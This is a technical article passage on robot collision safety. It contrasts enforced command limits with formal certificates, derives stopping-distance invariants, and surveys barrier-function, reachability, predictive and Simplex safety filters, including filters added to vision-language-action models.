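The word "certified" can also describe a probabilistic guarantee. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) guarantees, with a stated probability, that at most a stated fraction of its "certified" states violate the safety requirement. Some certified states may therefore be unsafe. Such a bound can be useful when nobody has an exact model of the robot, but it permits failures that a formal safety certificate rules out within its model.

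In the everyday sense, certification is a judgement by an outside body that a product meets a standard or a law. The body may accept a mathematical proof as evidence, but it can also examine hardware, manufacturing and user instructions. A proof is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robot to pass. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes a verified component that stops a robot near obstacles, acknowledges that a complete safety argument needs more than formal verification.

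Cardenas and colleagues write that ROSClaw's invariants are not "formal safety certificates", by which they mean certificates in the mathematical sense. They list formal verification of the invariants as future work.

### How a property holds, and what it is about

Discussions of robot safety often conflate two distinctions. The first is between enforcing a property while the robot runs and proving it beforehand. The second is between properties of commands and properties of the physical state, meaning where the robot, people and walls are and how they move. Either kind of property can be enforced at runtime or proved beforehand, so there are four combinations.

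| | About commands | About the physical state |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforced while running** | ROSClaw's validator blocks direct velocity commands above 1.0 m/s | An enforcer overrides a drone's commands to keep the drone inside a permitted area |
| **Proved beforehand** | A machine-checked proof shows that a speed clamp never outputs more than 1.0 m/s | A barrier certificate shows that the corridor robot never reaches the wall |

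Proving ROSClaw's speed limit would move it from the top left of this table to the bottom left, where it would still be a limit on commands. To rule out collisions, engineers need a property from the right-hand column. People who contrast "enforced invariants" with "formal certificates" usually mean the top left and bottom right, which makes it look as if ROSClaw lacks only a proof.

Both rows can apply to the same system, because engineers can prove in advance that enforcement will work. They usually need such a proof for physical properties, because the enforcer can change only commands. Unless someone has proved how the drone responds to those commands, tests are the only evidence that the enforcer works.

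### Hard cases

A speed clamp is code that replaces an excessive value with the nearest permitted one. Two lines are enough for a proposed forward speed u:

a = min(u, 1.0)

output = max(a, −1.0)

The first line makes a at most 1.0. The second returns the larger of a and −1.0, so the output lies between −1.0 and 1.0. Lean could check this argument almost instantly. The result is a formal certificate with all five parts. Its model is the two lines of code, it allows any starting input, it assumes that u is an ordinary number and not NaN, and its property is the bound on the output. The certificate does not include the robot's position.

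Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, proves the same kind of result for a more elaborate monitor for robots that work beside people. The monitor compares the distance to a person, the robot's speed and the contact force with preset thresholds. It rates the situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency, and responds by letting the robot continue, slowing it, stopping it or triggering an emergency stop. Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean, so the proofs apply to the code that runs and not to a separate description of it. Rashid proves in two theorems that the robot continues unrestricted only when the monitor has rated the situation safe, and that the monitor always chooses the mildest response its policy allows.

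These theorems hold for every choice of thresholds, which makes the monitor easy to reuse, but they also hold for a bad choice, such as a stopping threshold of one centimetre. Rashid leaves the choice to whoever builds the robot, and the proofs do not cover how sensors supply the measurements. The monitor has not yet run on a physical robot.

A stop rule can therefore have a correct proof and still fail to prevent a collision. Suppose engineers prove that the corridor robot's software always commands a stop when the laser measures less than 0.3 m to an obstacle. At 1.0 m/s, the robot needs 0.5 m to stop. Even if it starts braking exactly 0.3 m from a person who is standing still, it hits them at about 0.63 m/s. The proof is still correct, because it covers only whether the software issues the stop command. If the engineers had tried to prove that the robot never touches the person, they would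 have found the problem, because that proof fails with a 0.3 m threshold.

Some filters run live but rely on a proof about the robot's motion. Yun and colleagues start with a small set of states and a simple controller that provably keeps the robot inside it. They then train a backup controller to bring the robot into that set from further away. While the robot operates, their filter calculates the path it would take under the backup controller. If a proposed command would make a safe return impossible, the filter changes the command as little as necessary. The learned backup needs no proof because the filter counts a state as recoverable only if the calculated path is safe.

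This system's filter enforces a condition on each command, and its certificate is a theorem showing that commands meeting the condition keep the robot safe. The theorem assumes that the equations of motion are known and that the controller updates fast enough. Wang and colleagues warn that a verified filter can fail when its assumptions about state or timing are wrong. The filter kept simulated robots safe in every trial that Yun and colleagues ran, but those trials are test evidence, separate from the theorem.

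*LEAP* (2026) describes a robot controller that runs a proof-like check on each action before the robot takes it. For an instruction such as "Pick up the mug", a language model, another trained model or a person writes the requirements in Lean. A solver then proposes an action, and a verifier accepts it only if that action and all slightly different ones satisfy the requirements in every scene consistent with what the robot has observed. This is a strong check on physical conditions, but it covers only one action at a time. A certificate for the whole task would also need to show that a safe action is always available next, or that the robot can safely wait if there is none.

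### Is the speed limit already a certificate?

One could object that Cardenas and colleagues are too modest in distinguishing the invariant from a formal safety certificate. They write that the speed limit holds "by construction", because the validator rejects every command that breaks it. The limit is a safety property in the technical sense, and the proof seems to take one line.

The objection is right that the invariant can become a certificate, but the one-line argument covers only the comparison between a speed and a limit. A certificate for ROSClaw's invariant would also need a model of how a command passes through the plugin. The premises that no command skips the check and that nothing alters a command afterwards would each have to be proved or stated as an assumption. This is real work, though probably much easier than modelling a moving robot and the people around it.

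The finished certificate would still cover only messages, so an accurate description would be "a proof that no direct velocity command sent through ROSClaw exceeds the limit". If a manufacturer shortened this to "formally certified safe", customers would reasonably expect the robot not to run into them. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the guarantees of filters and shields should not share a single safety label, because they may rest on a simplified model, on bounded disturbances or only on experiments.

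A proved limit on commands is still useful in a proof about motion. If no command from any source exceeds 1.0 m/s, and the wheels never turn faster than commanded, the corridor robot travels at most 0.1 m between decisions. A proof of collision avoidance can use that figure, but it also needs the braking distance, the range of the sensors and a limit on how fast a person can approach.

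## Why limits on commands do not rule out collisions

Suppose a wall is 0.3 m ahead of the corridor robot, and the learned planner commands a forward speed of 0.5 m/s. The limit is 1.0 m/s, so the validator allows the command. If the robot holds that speed, it hits the wall 0.6 seconds later, even though the software has worked correctly and every command satisfies the invariant.

A lower limit only delays the collision. At 0.1 m/s, the robot reaches the same wall after 3 seconds. If a rule always permits some forward speed u, a robot that holds this speed reaches a wall at distance d after d/u seconds. A rule about commands alone must forbid all forward motion or permit a collision. To prevent collisions while still allowing forward motion, a rule has to depend on where the wall is and how fast the robot is already moving.

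### The distance a robot needs to stop

The obvious alternative, requiring the gap d between the robot and the wall to stay above zero, is not inductive, because the condition can be true now and false a moment later whatever the controller does. A robot 0.05 m from the wall and moving toward it at 1.0 m/s satisfies the condition, but it will hit the wall because it needs 0.5 m to stop even with full braking.

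An inductive condition has to include the braking distance. A robot that moves at speed v and loses speed at a rate b stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/2b. For the corridor robot, with b = 1.0 m/s², this is 0.5 m from a speed of 1.0 m/s and 0.125 m from 0.5 m/s. For a robot among stationary obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues use the invariant:

d > v²/2b

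Full braking preserves this condition. Let m = d − v²/(2b), the gap that would remain if the robot braked fully from now on. During full braking, d shrinks at the rate v. The braking distance, v²/(2b), also shrinks at the rate v, because its derivative is v/b times the derivative of v, and v falls at the rate b. So m stays constant.

For example, a robot 0.6 m from the wall at 1.0 m/s has m = 0.1 m. After 0.1 s of full braking, the gap is 0.505 m, the speed is 0.9 m/s and the braking distance is 0.405 m, so m is still 0.1 m. The robot stops 0.1 m from the wall.

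Whenever a moving robot does anything other than brake fully, m shrinks. It shrinks at the rate v at a steady speed, and at the rate v(1 + a/b) if the robot accelerates at a rate a, because the gap closes while the braking distance grows. The invariant therefore holds only if the controller starts braking before m reaches zero.

### The time until the next decision

A controller makes decisions at intervals, and the robot carries on in between. Let ε be the longest possible time between decisions, including any delay in the sensors and brakes. If the robot holds its speed, the gap at the next decision will be d − εv. The controller may therefore let it continue only if:

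d > v²/2b + εv

At 1.0 m/s with decisions every 0.1 s, the corridor robot needs a gap of at least 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.60 m. If the gap is smaller, the controller has to brake immediately.

A robot that speeds up before the next decision covers more ground and then needs longer to stop. For a maximum acceleration A, Mitsch and colleagues derive this condition:

d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

At 0.5 m/s, a robot that might accelerate at 1.0 m/s² needs 0.235 m to stop, or 0.175 m if it holds its speed. A robot at the speed limit cannot accelerate further, so A is zero and the simpler formula applies. The enforced speed limit therefore helps with the proof, provided it covers every source of commands and the wheels follow those commands accurately.

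Some collision avoidance methods leave out the reaction time. The dynamic window approach, published in 1997, keeps only the combinations of speed and turning rate that would let the robot stop before the nearest obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues point out that its formula assumes braking can begin at once. The formula would let the corridor robot drive at 1.0 m/s when it is 0.5 m from a wall. If braking then starts 0.1 s late, the robot hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s.

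The delay matters far more when a language model decides when to brake. If the next decision comes after 2 s, the robot needs 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5 m to avoid the wall. Cardenas and colleagues measured average turns of 1.3 to 2.3 s, which correspond to 1.8 to 2.8 m.

However, a proof cannot use an average, because ε has to cover the slowest decision. The slowest model in the ROSClaw tests took longer than 3.8 seconds, which corresponds to 4.3 m, on 5% of its turns. A model on a remote server may not reply at all.

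A timeout can limit the delay. By default, the wheel controller described earlier stops the robot when no new command has arrived for half a second. If no other program keeps repeating the old command, the robot travels at most 0.5 m before it starts to brake, so a gap of just over 1.0 m is enough room to stop.

### States in which a collision is inevitable

When the gap is smaller than v²/2b, the robot will hit the wall whatever its controller does. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, named the states in which a robot will eventually collide no matter what path it then follows.

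*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. The vehicle has not touched the wall, but neither braking nor steering can prevent a collision. The set of such states grows with the square of the speed. At very low speeds, it contains little more than the states already in collision.

To prevent a collision, a monitor has to intervene while the robot is still in a safe set, which is a set of harmless states that the controller can keep the robot in forever. For the corridor robot and a wall, the states with d > v²/2b form a safe set.

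In most other settings, finding the inevitable collision states is much harder. On an open floor the robot can swerve as well as brake, so its direction matters. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of passages. A crash may be inevitable once the plane enters, and also from any earlier state in which it can no longer avoid entering. LaValle knew of no practical way to determine accurately whether a crash is inevitable from a given state. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations are either too cautious or fail to guarantee safety.

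People can also walk into a robot that has stopped. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) considers a robot on a straight path with an object approaching at a constant speed V. To avoid contact, the robot has to brake and then reverse until it is moving away as fast as the object is approaching. If it starts at speed v and both brakes and accelerates in reverse at rate b, it needs an initial gap of (v + V)²/(2b). For the corridor robot at 1.0 m/s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the gap is 3.38 m.

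But the speed limit applies in reverse too, so the corridor robot can't back away faster than 1.0 m/s. If the person keeps walking and the robot can't leave the corridor, they will eventually touch, however far apart they start. No controller can prevent this without breaking the speed limit.

Fraichard also examined the collision avoidance methods of four museum and exhibition guide robots and an automated wheelchair. These robots had operated in crowded places without noticeable collision problems, but none of the methods guaranteed safety around moving people. The guide robots' methods treated people as stationary. The wheelchair's method predicted people's movement but ignored collisions beyond a certain time ahead.

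Fraichard conjectured that the robots had avoided collisions only because people got out of their way, and suggested that the result could have been different among blind people. He did not test this, but a good record among alert visitors is weak evidence of how a robot will behave around someone who hasn't noticed it.

### Four kinds of collision safety

A robot cannot guarantee that nobody will ever touch it, so engineers prove more limited properties. Mitsch and colleagues proved four, which differ in what they require of the robot and assume about obstacles.

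**Static safety** means that the robot never touches a stationary obstacle. It requires the distance derived above for the wall, and does not cover moving people.

**Passive safety** means that the robot is never moving when a collision happens, though someone may still walk into it. Mitsch and colleagues take this definition from Maček, Vasquez and colleagues (2009), in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, settle for the same property because, they argue, a robot with a limited view of unfamiliar, changing surroundings cannot guarantee that there will never be a collision.

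The proof of passive safety assumes that obstacles never exceed a known speed V. They may otherwise move however they like, including straight at the robot. The gap must cover the robot's own stopping distance and how far an obstacle can travel before the robot stops:

d > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

At the speed limit, the corridor robot takes up to 0.1 s to react and 1.0 s to brake, covering 0.60 m before it stops. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in those 1.1 s. The robot therefore has to start reacting while the person is still about 2.36 m away, almost four times the distance it needs to stop for a wall.

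A passively safe robot can still cause an accident by stopping in a bad place. Suppose someone is pushing a loaded trolley down a corridor at 1.6 m/s. If the robot stops just in front of it, the person may be unable to stop in time.

**Passive friendly safety** requires the robot to leave enough room for the obstacle to stop as well. The proof also assumes a maximum reaction time τ for the obstacle and a minimum braking rate c. The required gap increases by:

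V²/2c + τV

If the person takes half a second to react and can slow the trolley by 1.0 m/s every second, stopping adds 1.28 + 0.80 = 2.08 m, for a total of 4.44 m. The proof shows only that the trolley can stop in time, not that the person will stop it.

**Passive orientation safety** accounts for obstacles that the robot's sensors cannot detect. The robot keeps the passive safety distance from obstacles in view and takes only paths on which it can stop before leaving the area it has observed. Obstacles outside that area are responsible for keeping out of its way. Mitsch and colleagues consider this reasonable on roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where the robot is going.

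In the corridor, it would make a person behind a doorway responsible for avoiding a robot they may not have seen. To be passively safe instead, the robot would have to assume that someone could come out of any open doorway at 1.6 m/s. It would have to travel slower than about 0.19 m/s when half a metre from such a doorway, even if it was not accelerating.

The table gives the distances for the corridor robot at 1.0 m/s. Errors in the measured positions and speeds would increase all of them.

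| Kind of safety | What the robot guarantees | What the proof assumes about obstacles | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | It never touches an obstacle | They do not move | 0.60 m |
| Passive | It is never moving when a collision happens | They move at 1.6 m/s or less | 2.36 m |
| Passive friendly | It is passively safe and leaves obstacles room to stop | They also have a known reaction time and braking rate | 4.44 m for the trolley |
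| Passive orientation | It is passively safe around obstacles in view and stays within the area it has observed | Those in view move at 1.6 m/s or less, and hidden ones keep out of its way | 2.36 m to people in view, and 0.60 m of visible path |

Mitsch and colleagues proved all four properties in KeYmaera X, a newer version of the KeYmaera theorem prover. In their basic model, the robot drives forward along curved paths. Its controller can brake at any time, stay still if it has already stopped, or, only when the distance condition holds, choose a new curve and accelerate. The model leaves open how the controller chooses among the permitted options, so the proof also applies to a learned planner whose commands satisfy the same conditions.

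The inductive invariant for passive safety is that a moving robot always has a gap greater than v²/2b + Vv/b. The team supplied this invariant and other hints in a 12-line script, which KeYmaera X expanded into a proof of about 52,000 steps in under five minutes. Further proofs cover obstacles that change direction any number of times between the robot's decisions, and any number of obstacles at once.

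Stronger guarantees require a robot to move more slowly. Mitsch and colleagues calculated the maximum speed of a robot that can accelerate and brake at 1.0 m/s² and makes decisions every 0.05 s. With an obstacle 0.25 m away, as in a narrow doorway, the robot can travel at up to 0.61 m/s if obstacles are stationary. If obstacles can move at 1.0 m/s, passive safety limits it to 0.12 m/s.

Althoff and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that robots in crowds stop and wait too often if they strictly avoid inevitable collision states. They instead estimate the probability of a collision from each state, so the robot can proceed when the risk is acceptably low, but without the guarantee that strict avoidance provides.

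### ROSClaw's proximity guard

A validator can enforce a distance condition as well as a speed limit. Mitsch and colleagues use a method called ModelPlex to derive such runtime checks from their proofs. ROSClaw has a simpler check, an optional guard that uses the laser sensor to block forward motion when an obstacle is within 0.35 m. It would block the command at the start of this section because the wall was 0.3 m away.

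The guard uses the same distance at every speed, although the stopping distance depends on speed. Suppose software checks the distance every 0.1 s and brakes the corridor robot as soon as an obstacle is within 0.35 m. The highest speed at which this prevents a collision with a wall satisfies:

v²/2 + 0.1v = 0.35

The solution is about 0.74 m/s. At the permitted 1.0 m/s, the robot would hit the wall at between 0.55 and 0.71 m/s, depending on how soon the next check came after it crossed the threshold. For passive safety around a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the threshold is enough only if the robot is moving slower than about 0.11 m/s.

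The TurtleBot3 in the ROSClaw experiments has a top speed of 0.26 m/s. If it brakes as well as the corridor robot is assumed to, it needs about 0.06 m to stop for a wall, so the 0.35 m threshold is ample. The same threshold could be dangerous on a faster robot.

How often the guard runs matters even more. Cardenas and colleagues describe validation before each tool call and mention no checks between calls. In one of their tests, Llama 4 Maverick responded to "shake and bake" with a single forward command of 0.5 m/s for one second. Suppose the corridor robot receives this command with a wall 0.4 m ahead. The guard allows it because the wall is beyond the threshold, and the robot hits the wall 0.8 seconds later, probably before the model has finished its next turn.

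If the guard runs once every 2 s, a threshold of 0.35 m is enough only at speeds below about 0.17 m/s. The guard also needs to monitor the distance continuously and send its own stop command, because the robot may still be carrying out an earlier command when the guard rejects a new one.

### Would a lower speed limit make collisions harmless?

For some robots, it is reasonable to argue that collisions don't matter if the robot is slow enough. Fraichard, for example, is not worried about a robot vacuum cleaner knocking into furniture or a pet. The argument works best for a light robot with a soft, rounded body and weak motors that moves on a level floor and carries nothing dangerous. Engineers can then aim to prevent harmful contact instead of all contact.

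A speed limit that keeps a light robot's collisions harmless may not do the same for a heavy robot, because a moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. At 0.25 m/s, a 2 kg robot has about 0.06 joules of kinetic energy, while a 200 kg robot has 6.25 joules.

Pinching can cause injury even when the initial impact is gentle. If a robot traps someone's foot against a wall, the force depends mainly on how hard its motors can push. When the foot slows the wheels, a controller trying to hold 0.1 m/s may increase the motor power, so the force grows while the commanded speed stays within the limit. Preventing this requires a limit on force, or a way to detect the contact and release the person.

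A robot can roll off the top of a staircase at 0.1 m/s. Gravity then accelerates it, and it may hit someone below much faster than any command specified.

The load can also be more dangerous than the robot. A slow robot can spill boiling water on someone or push a knife into them. A robot that brakes hard to avoid a collision may topple a tall stack of boxes it is carrying. A velocity command contains no information about the load, so a speed that is harmless with one load may be dangerous with another.

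## What a collision avoidance layer needs

A layer that checks each command against the robot's speed and surroundings has six parts:

1. Distance measurements that are recent enough to act on. In 0.1 s, the corridor robot can advance 0.10 m and a person can walk 0.16 m towards it, so a reading of that age may overstate the gap by 0.26 m.
2. A bound on how obstacles move, such as a top walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Without one, no distance is large enough.
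3. A safe set that takes account of the robot's speed and brakes as well as the gap.
4. A filter that corrects commands faster than a hazard develops. A language model's two-second turn is too slow, because a person can walk 3.2 m in that time.
5. A fallback, such as braking to a stop, that works from every state in the safe set.
6. Priority over the planner. When the filter's command differs from the planner's, the motors have to follow the filter, whichever program sent the original command.

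ROSClaw's proximity guard has a distance measurement and a fixed threshold, but little else that a collision avoidance layer needs. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) reports that the most widely used safety filters rely on control barrier functions, which supply both the safe set and the filter's rule.

### Control barrier functions

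Suppose the corridor robot is approaching a wall and must stay at least d_min = 0.35 m away from it, the same threshold ROSClaw's guard uses. Let h = d − d_min, where d is the distance to the wall. The robot satisfies the requirement as long as h ≥ 0.

A control barrier function limits how fast h may fall, and the limit gets stricter as h gets smaller:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. When h reaches zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so h cannot fall further.

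For now, treat the robot's speed v as the command and assume that the robot adopts it instantly. The distance to the wall shrinks at the rate v, so dh/dt = −v and the rule becomes:

v ≤ γh

With γ = 1 per second and the wall 0.85 m away, h is 0.50 m and the robot may drive at up to 0.50 m/s. The filter leaves a planner command of 0.3 m/s unchanged and lowers one of 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s. At 0.45 m from the wall, it allows at most 0.1 m/s. If the robot always drives at the limit, h halves about every 0.7 s and never reaches zero.

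A larger γ lets the robot slow down later. With γ = 1, the filter starts slowing a robot moving at 1.0 m/s when the wall is 1.35 m away. With γ = 5, it starts at 0.55 m.

The controller in the earlier barrier certificate, v = min(1.0, d − 0.5), follows the same rule with γ = 1 and d_min = 0.5 m, but that certificate covered only one controller. A control barrier function is more general. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) defines its key property as having at least one command that satisfies the rule in every state with h ≥ 0. The filter can therefore supervise any planner, including one that nobody can analyse.

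When a command has several components, the filter looks for the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the rule. Suppose a robot arm's hand is near a glass, and the planner proposes moving at 0.4 m/s towards the glass and 0.3 m/s sideways. If γh is 0.1 m/s, the filter reduces the motion towards the glass to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways motion alone. In general, the filter minimises

‖u − u_planner‖²

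over all commands u that satisfy the rule. For most robot models the rule is a linear inequality in u, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve very quickly. Each additional obstacle adds another inequality.

### Limited brakes and periodic decisions

The speed rule fails if the robot cannot slow down as quickly as the rule requires. With γ = 4, the filter lets the corridor robot drive at 1.0 m/s until the wall is 0.60 m away. The robot then needs 0.5 m to stop, so it comes to rest 0.10 m from the wall, inside the 0.35 m margin.

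A better model treats acceleration a as the command. The function h = d − d_min no longer works, because its rate of change is −v whatever the acceleration is, so the rule places no limit on a. The remedy is to subtract the braking distance:

h = d − d_min − v²/2b

This is the braking margin m from the previous section, reduced by d_min, and it shrinks at the same rate, v(1 + a/b). For a moving robot, the rule dh/dt ≥ −γh becomes:

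a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

Suppose the corridor robot is driving at 1.0 m/s and the wall is 1.05 m away. Then h = 1.05 − 0.35 − 0.50 = 0.20 m. With γ = 1, the acceleration can be at most −0.8 m/s², so the robot must brake at 80% or more of its full rate. If h falls to zero, the robot must brake fully, which it can do. An acceptable command therefore exists in every state with h ≥ 0, as the definition requires.

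The filter also has to work between decisions. If the robot holds a speed v for an interval T, h falls by vT. The speed rule allows v = γh, so the next value of h may be as low as:

h − γhT = (1 − γT)h

This stays at or above zero only if γ ≤ 1/T. With decisions every 0.1 s, γ can be at most 10 per second. If γ were 20, the filter would allow 1.0 m/s at 0.40 m from the wall, and the robot would be at 0.30 m by the next decision. With decisions every 2 s, γ can be at most 0.5 per second, and the robot may drive at 1.0 m/s only when the wall is at least 2.35 m away.

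The same bound on γ works for the version with limited brakes, provided the robot holds its speed or slows down during the interval. If the robot speeds up, it travels further than it would at its current speed, so the filter has to predict h at the end of the interval and check that it is still at least zero.

### When no command satisfies the rule

If a person walks towards the robot at speed V, the simple speed rule becomes v ≤ γh − V. With γ = 1 and a person 0.85 m away walking at 1.6 m/s, the rule requires v ≤ −1.1 m/s. The robot cannot reverse that fast, so the filter has no permitted command to choose.

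Chen and colleagues' definition allows commands of any size, but real motors have limits. A function that meets the definition may therefore leave the filter with no permitted command that a real robot's motors can carry out.

For the corridor robot, the solution is to aim for passive safety instead, using the distance from the previous section:

h = d − d_min − v²/2b − Vv/b

Full braking keeps this h from falling until the robot has stopped, even if the person walks straight at it. After that the person may come closer than 0.35 m, which passive safety permits. The drawback is the excessive waiting in crowds described earlier. When a filter allows no forward motion at all, roboticists call it the freezing robot problem.

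Multiple obstacles can also leave the filter with no command that satisfies every inequality. If one person approaches from the front and another from behind, the robot may be able to satisfy the inequality for either person, but not both at once. Engineers have to decide in advance what the robot does in that case and prove that this fallback is safe.

### Reachability, predictive filters and Simplex

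Someone still has to find a suitable h, which is hard for a robot that steers, carries loads or has many joints. The alternatives obtain the safe set differently.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis calculates the largest possible safe set. It starts from the collision states and works backwards to find the inevitable collision states, given the robot's dynamics and the assumed limits on obstacles. It produces a function that is positive in safe states and negative in the others. A filter based on this function can pass the planner's commands through unchanged until the robot nears the boundary of the safe set, and then apply the best evasive command.

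The calculation usually represents the states as a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six variables and notes that even small problems take seconds to minutes. Each solution also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot that discovers a new obstacle would have to repeat the calculation.

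Derajić trained neural networks on precomputed solutions, and these networks let robots estimate the safe set in real time. The networks learn only a correction, which the software subtracts from a directly calculated distance to the nearest obstacle. The correction is never negative, so the estimated safe set cannot include the obstacle itself. The estimate can still be wrong for states close to the obstacle, for example if a network underestimates how much room a fast robot needs, so it is not automatically a safety certificate.

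Reachability analysis can also run forwards from a proposed plan. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a simulated TurtleBot3 steered by GPT-4o, which proposes three steps at a time. The software calculates reachable sets for the plan and tries to adjust it if any of them overlaps an obstacle. If that fails, the robot continues with its last safe plan, which ends in a stop.

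The proof is by induction. The robot starts with a safe plan, and at each step it either adopts a new safe plan or keeps the old one, so it always has a safe plan. This holds for any language model, however poor its proposals are. The proof assumes that obstacles stand still, that the robot senses all of them at once, that it can brake within a known number of steps, and that recorded data captures its behaviour well enough. The robot had no collisions in the reported tests. The check took from 0.04 s (three obstacles, three steps) to 0.22 s (five obstacles, ten steps).

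Predictive safety filters use an optimiser to apply similar reasoning. They accept a command only if, after executing it, the robot would still have a path to a set of states where it can remain safe. Otherwise they adjust the command or follow the last path that passed the check.

The final set matters because a prediction covers a limited time. Suppose the corridor robot is driving at 1.0 m/s with a wall 0.6 m ahead, and the filter predicts only the next 0.5 s. The predicted path is collision-free but ends 0.1 m from the wall, where the robot can no longer stop in time. Requiring every path to end at a standstill prevents this. This requirement also limits the corridor robot to about 0.5 m/s, since it cannot stop from a higher speed within 0.5 s. A longer prediction would allow higher speeds but take more computation.

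In practice the optimiser may find no solution. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) attributes such failures to sensor noise and behaviour that the robot's model leaves out. The filter by Yun and colleagues checks the path under a backup controller. Under its model's assumptions, the filter avoids this problem because the backup controller's command always satisfies the filter's conditions.

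The Simplex design switches between controllers instead of correcting commands. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally developed it to test new, complex controllers safely. It combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects between them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes switching to the safe controller when the system approaches an unsafe region. On the corridor robot, the monitor could check every 0.1 s whether the robot could still stop if it waited until the next decision to brake. If not, the robot would brake immediately.

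The untrusted controller needs no proof, which makes Simplex attractive for learned planners. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents it as a way to limit a learned controller's authority when verifying the whole system is infeasible. But the robot can go only where the safe controller can provably recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this region by switching between several safe controllers. Their mobile robot, driven by a controller trained by imitation, stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults. They also note that safety filters can make a robot chatter, or alternate rapidly between commands.

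| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees under its assumptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A function h with an available command in every safe state | The robot stays where h ≥ 0 | Finding h, which may describe a smaller safe set than necessary |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | The robot's dynamics and the obstacles' positions and possible motion | The robot stays in the largest safe set | Computation that grows steeply with the number of variables |
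| Predictive filter | A model, a final safe set and an optimiser that runs at every decision | The robot always has a path to safety | Computation during operation, and failures to find a solution |
| Simplex | A trusted controller, the states from which it can recover, and a monitor | The robot can always recover, whatever the learned controller does | Abrupt takeovers and a limited region of operation |

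All four depend on the robot having a safe fallback action. For a wheeled robot this is usually stopping, but Derajić treats a standstill as safe only if the robot can remain stopped and the obstacles around it are stationary. A two-legged robot may fall over if it stops mid-step. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out. An arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table may keep pressing.

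If the corridor robot is in front of a fire exit or in the path of a forklift, its fallback might be to move clear before stopping. The safe set is then smaller, because it can include only states from which the robot has room for the whole manoeuvre.

### Filters on vision-language-action models

Since December 2025, several groups have added barrier filters to VLAs. Most of their experiments use π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, and SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path.

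*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeLIBERO and a filter called AEGIS. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names the object that the arm is most likely to hit. Software locates this object with depth cameras and fits an ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand, and the barrier function measures the separation between the two. The filter adjusts the hand's motion 20 times a second with γ = 10, which is within the simple bound of 20 for that rate. Each adjustment takes about 0.36 milliseconds.

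Choosing the obstacle once, at the start, is a weakness if objects move. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, instead update the obstacles at every step. They found an attention head in π0.5 whose activity indicates which object the VLA is about to reach for. Their filter treats every other object as an obstacle and tracks them with a camera. If the head's activity is unclear, the filter treats the target as an obstacle too.

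To compare filters with fixed and updated obstacle positions, Park and colleagues added obstacles that move across the scene in 1.5 s. Without a filter, π0.5 had a collision in 76% of episodes on average. A filter that kept the obstacle's initial position reduced this only to 71%, even though it received that position directly from the simulator. Updating the positions reduced it to 27%. With stationary obstacles, the robot collided in 27% of episodes with the updating filter and 21% with the fixed one, because the updating filter's position estimates contained errors. The updates and the filter together take 49 of the 50 milliseconds available for each step, so a slower computer would miss the deadline.

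Both of these filters protect only the hand. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, uses five ellipsoids to cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and follows a moving hazard by tracking points on it in the camera image. With stationary hazards, covering the wrist and forearm reduced the collision rate from 31% to 25%. When a person moved the hazard by hand, a small physical arm touched it in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without.

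In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) protect the whole arm and anything it is holding. Their software maps the occupied space and calculates a function h that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. Leaving out the held object raised the collision rate from 9% to 23%. On a physical arm, the VLA produced new actions 10 times a second, the map updated 40 times a second and the filter ran 150 times a second. The arm twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and h stayed positive throughout.

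| Filter | Obstacles | Collision rate without → with filter | Task success without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, Hu and colleagues | Stationary | 83% → 31% | 58% → 68% |
| Attention-guided, Park and colleagues | Moving | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Multi-link, Agarwal | Mostly moving | 66% → 27% | 63% → 61% |
| VLPSA, Wilkinson and colleagues | Stationary | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% |

The groups defined collisions and success differently, so small differences between rows mean little. But the overall reduction in collisions is well supported. When they reran AEGIS, Wilkinson and colleagues measured a collision rate of 27% and Agarwal measured 31%, both close to the original result.

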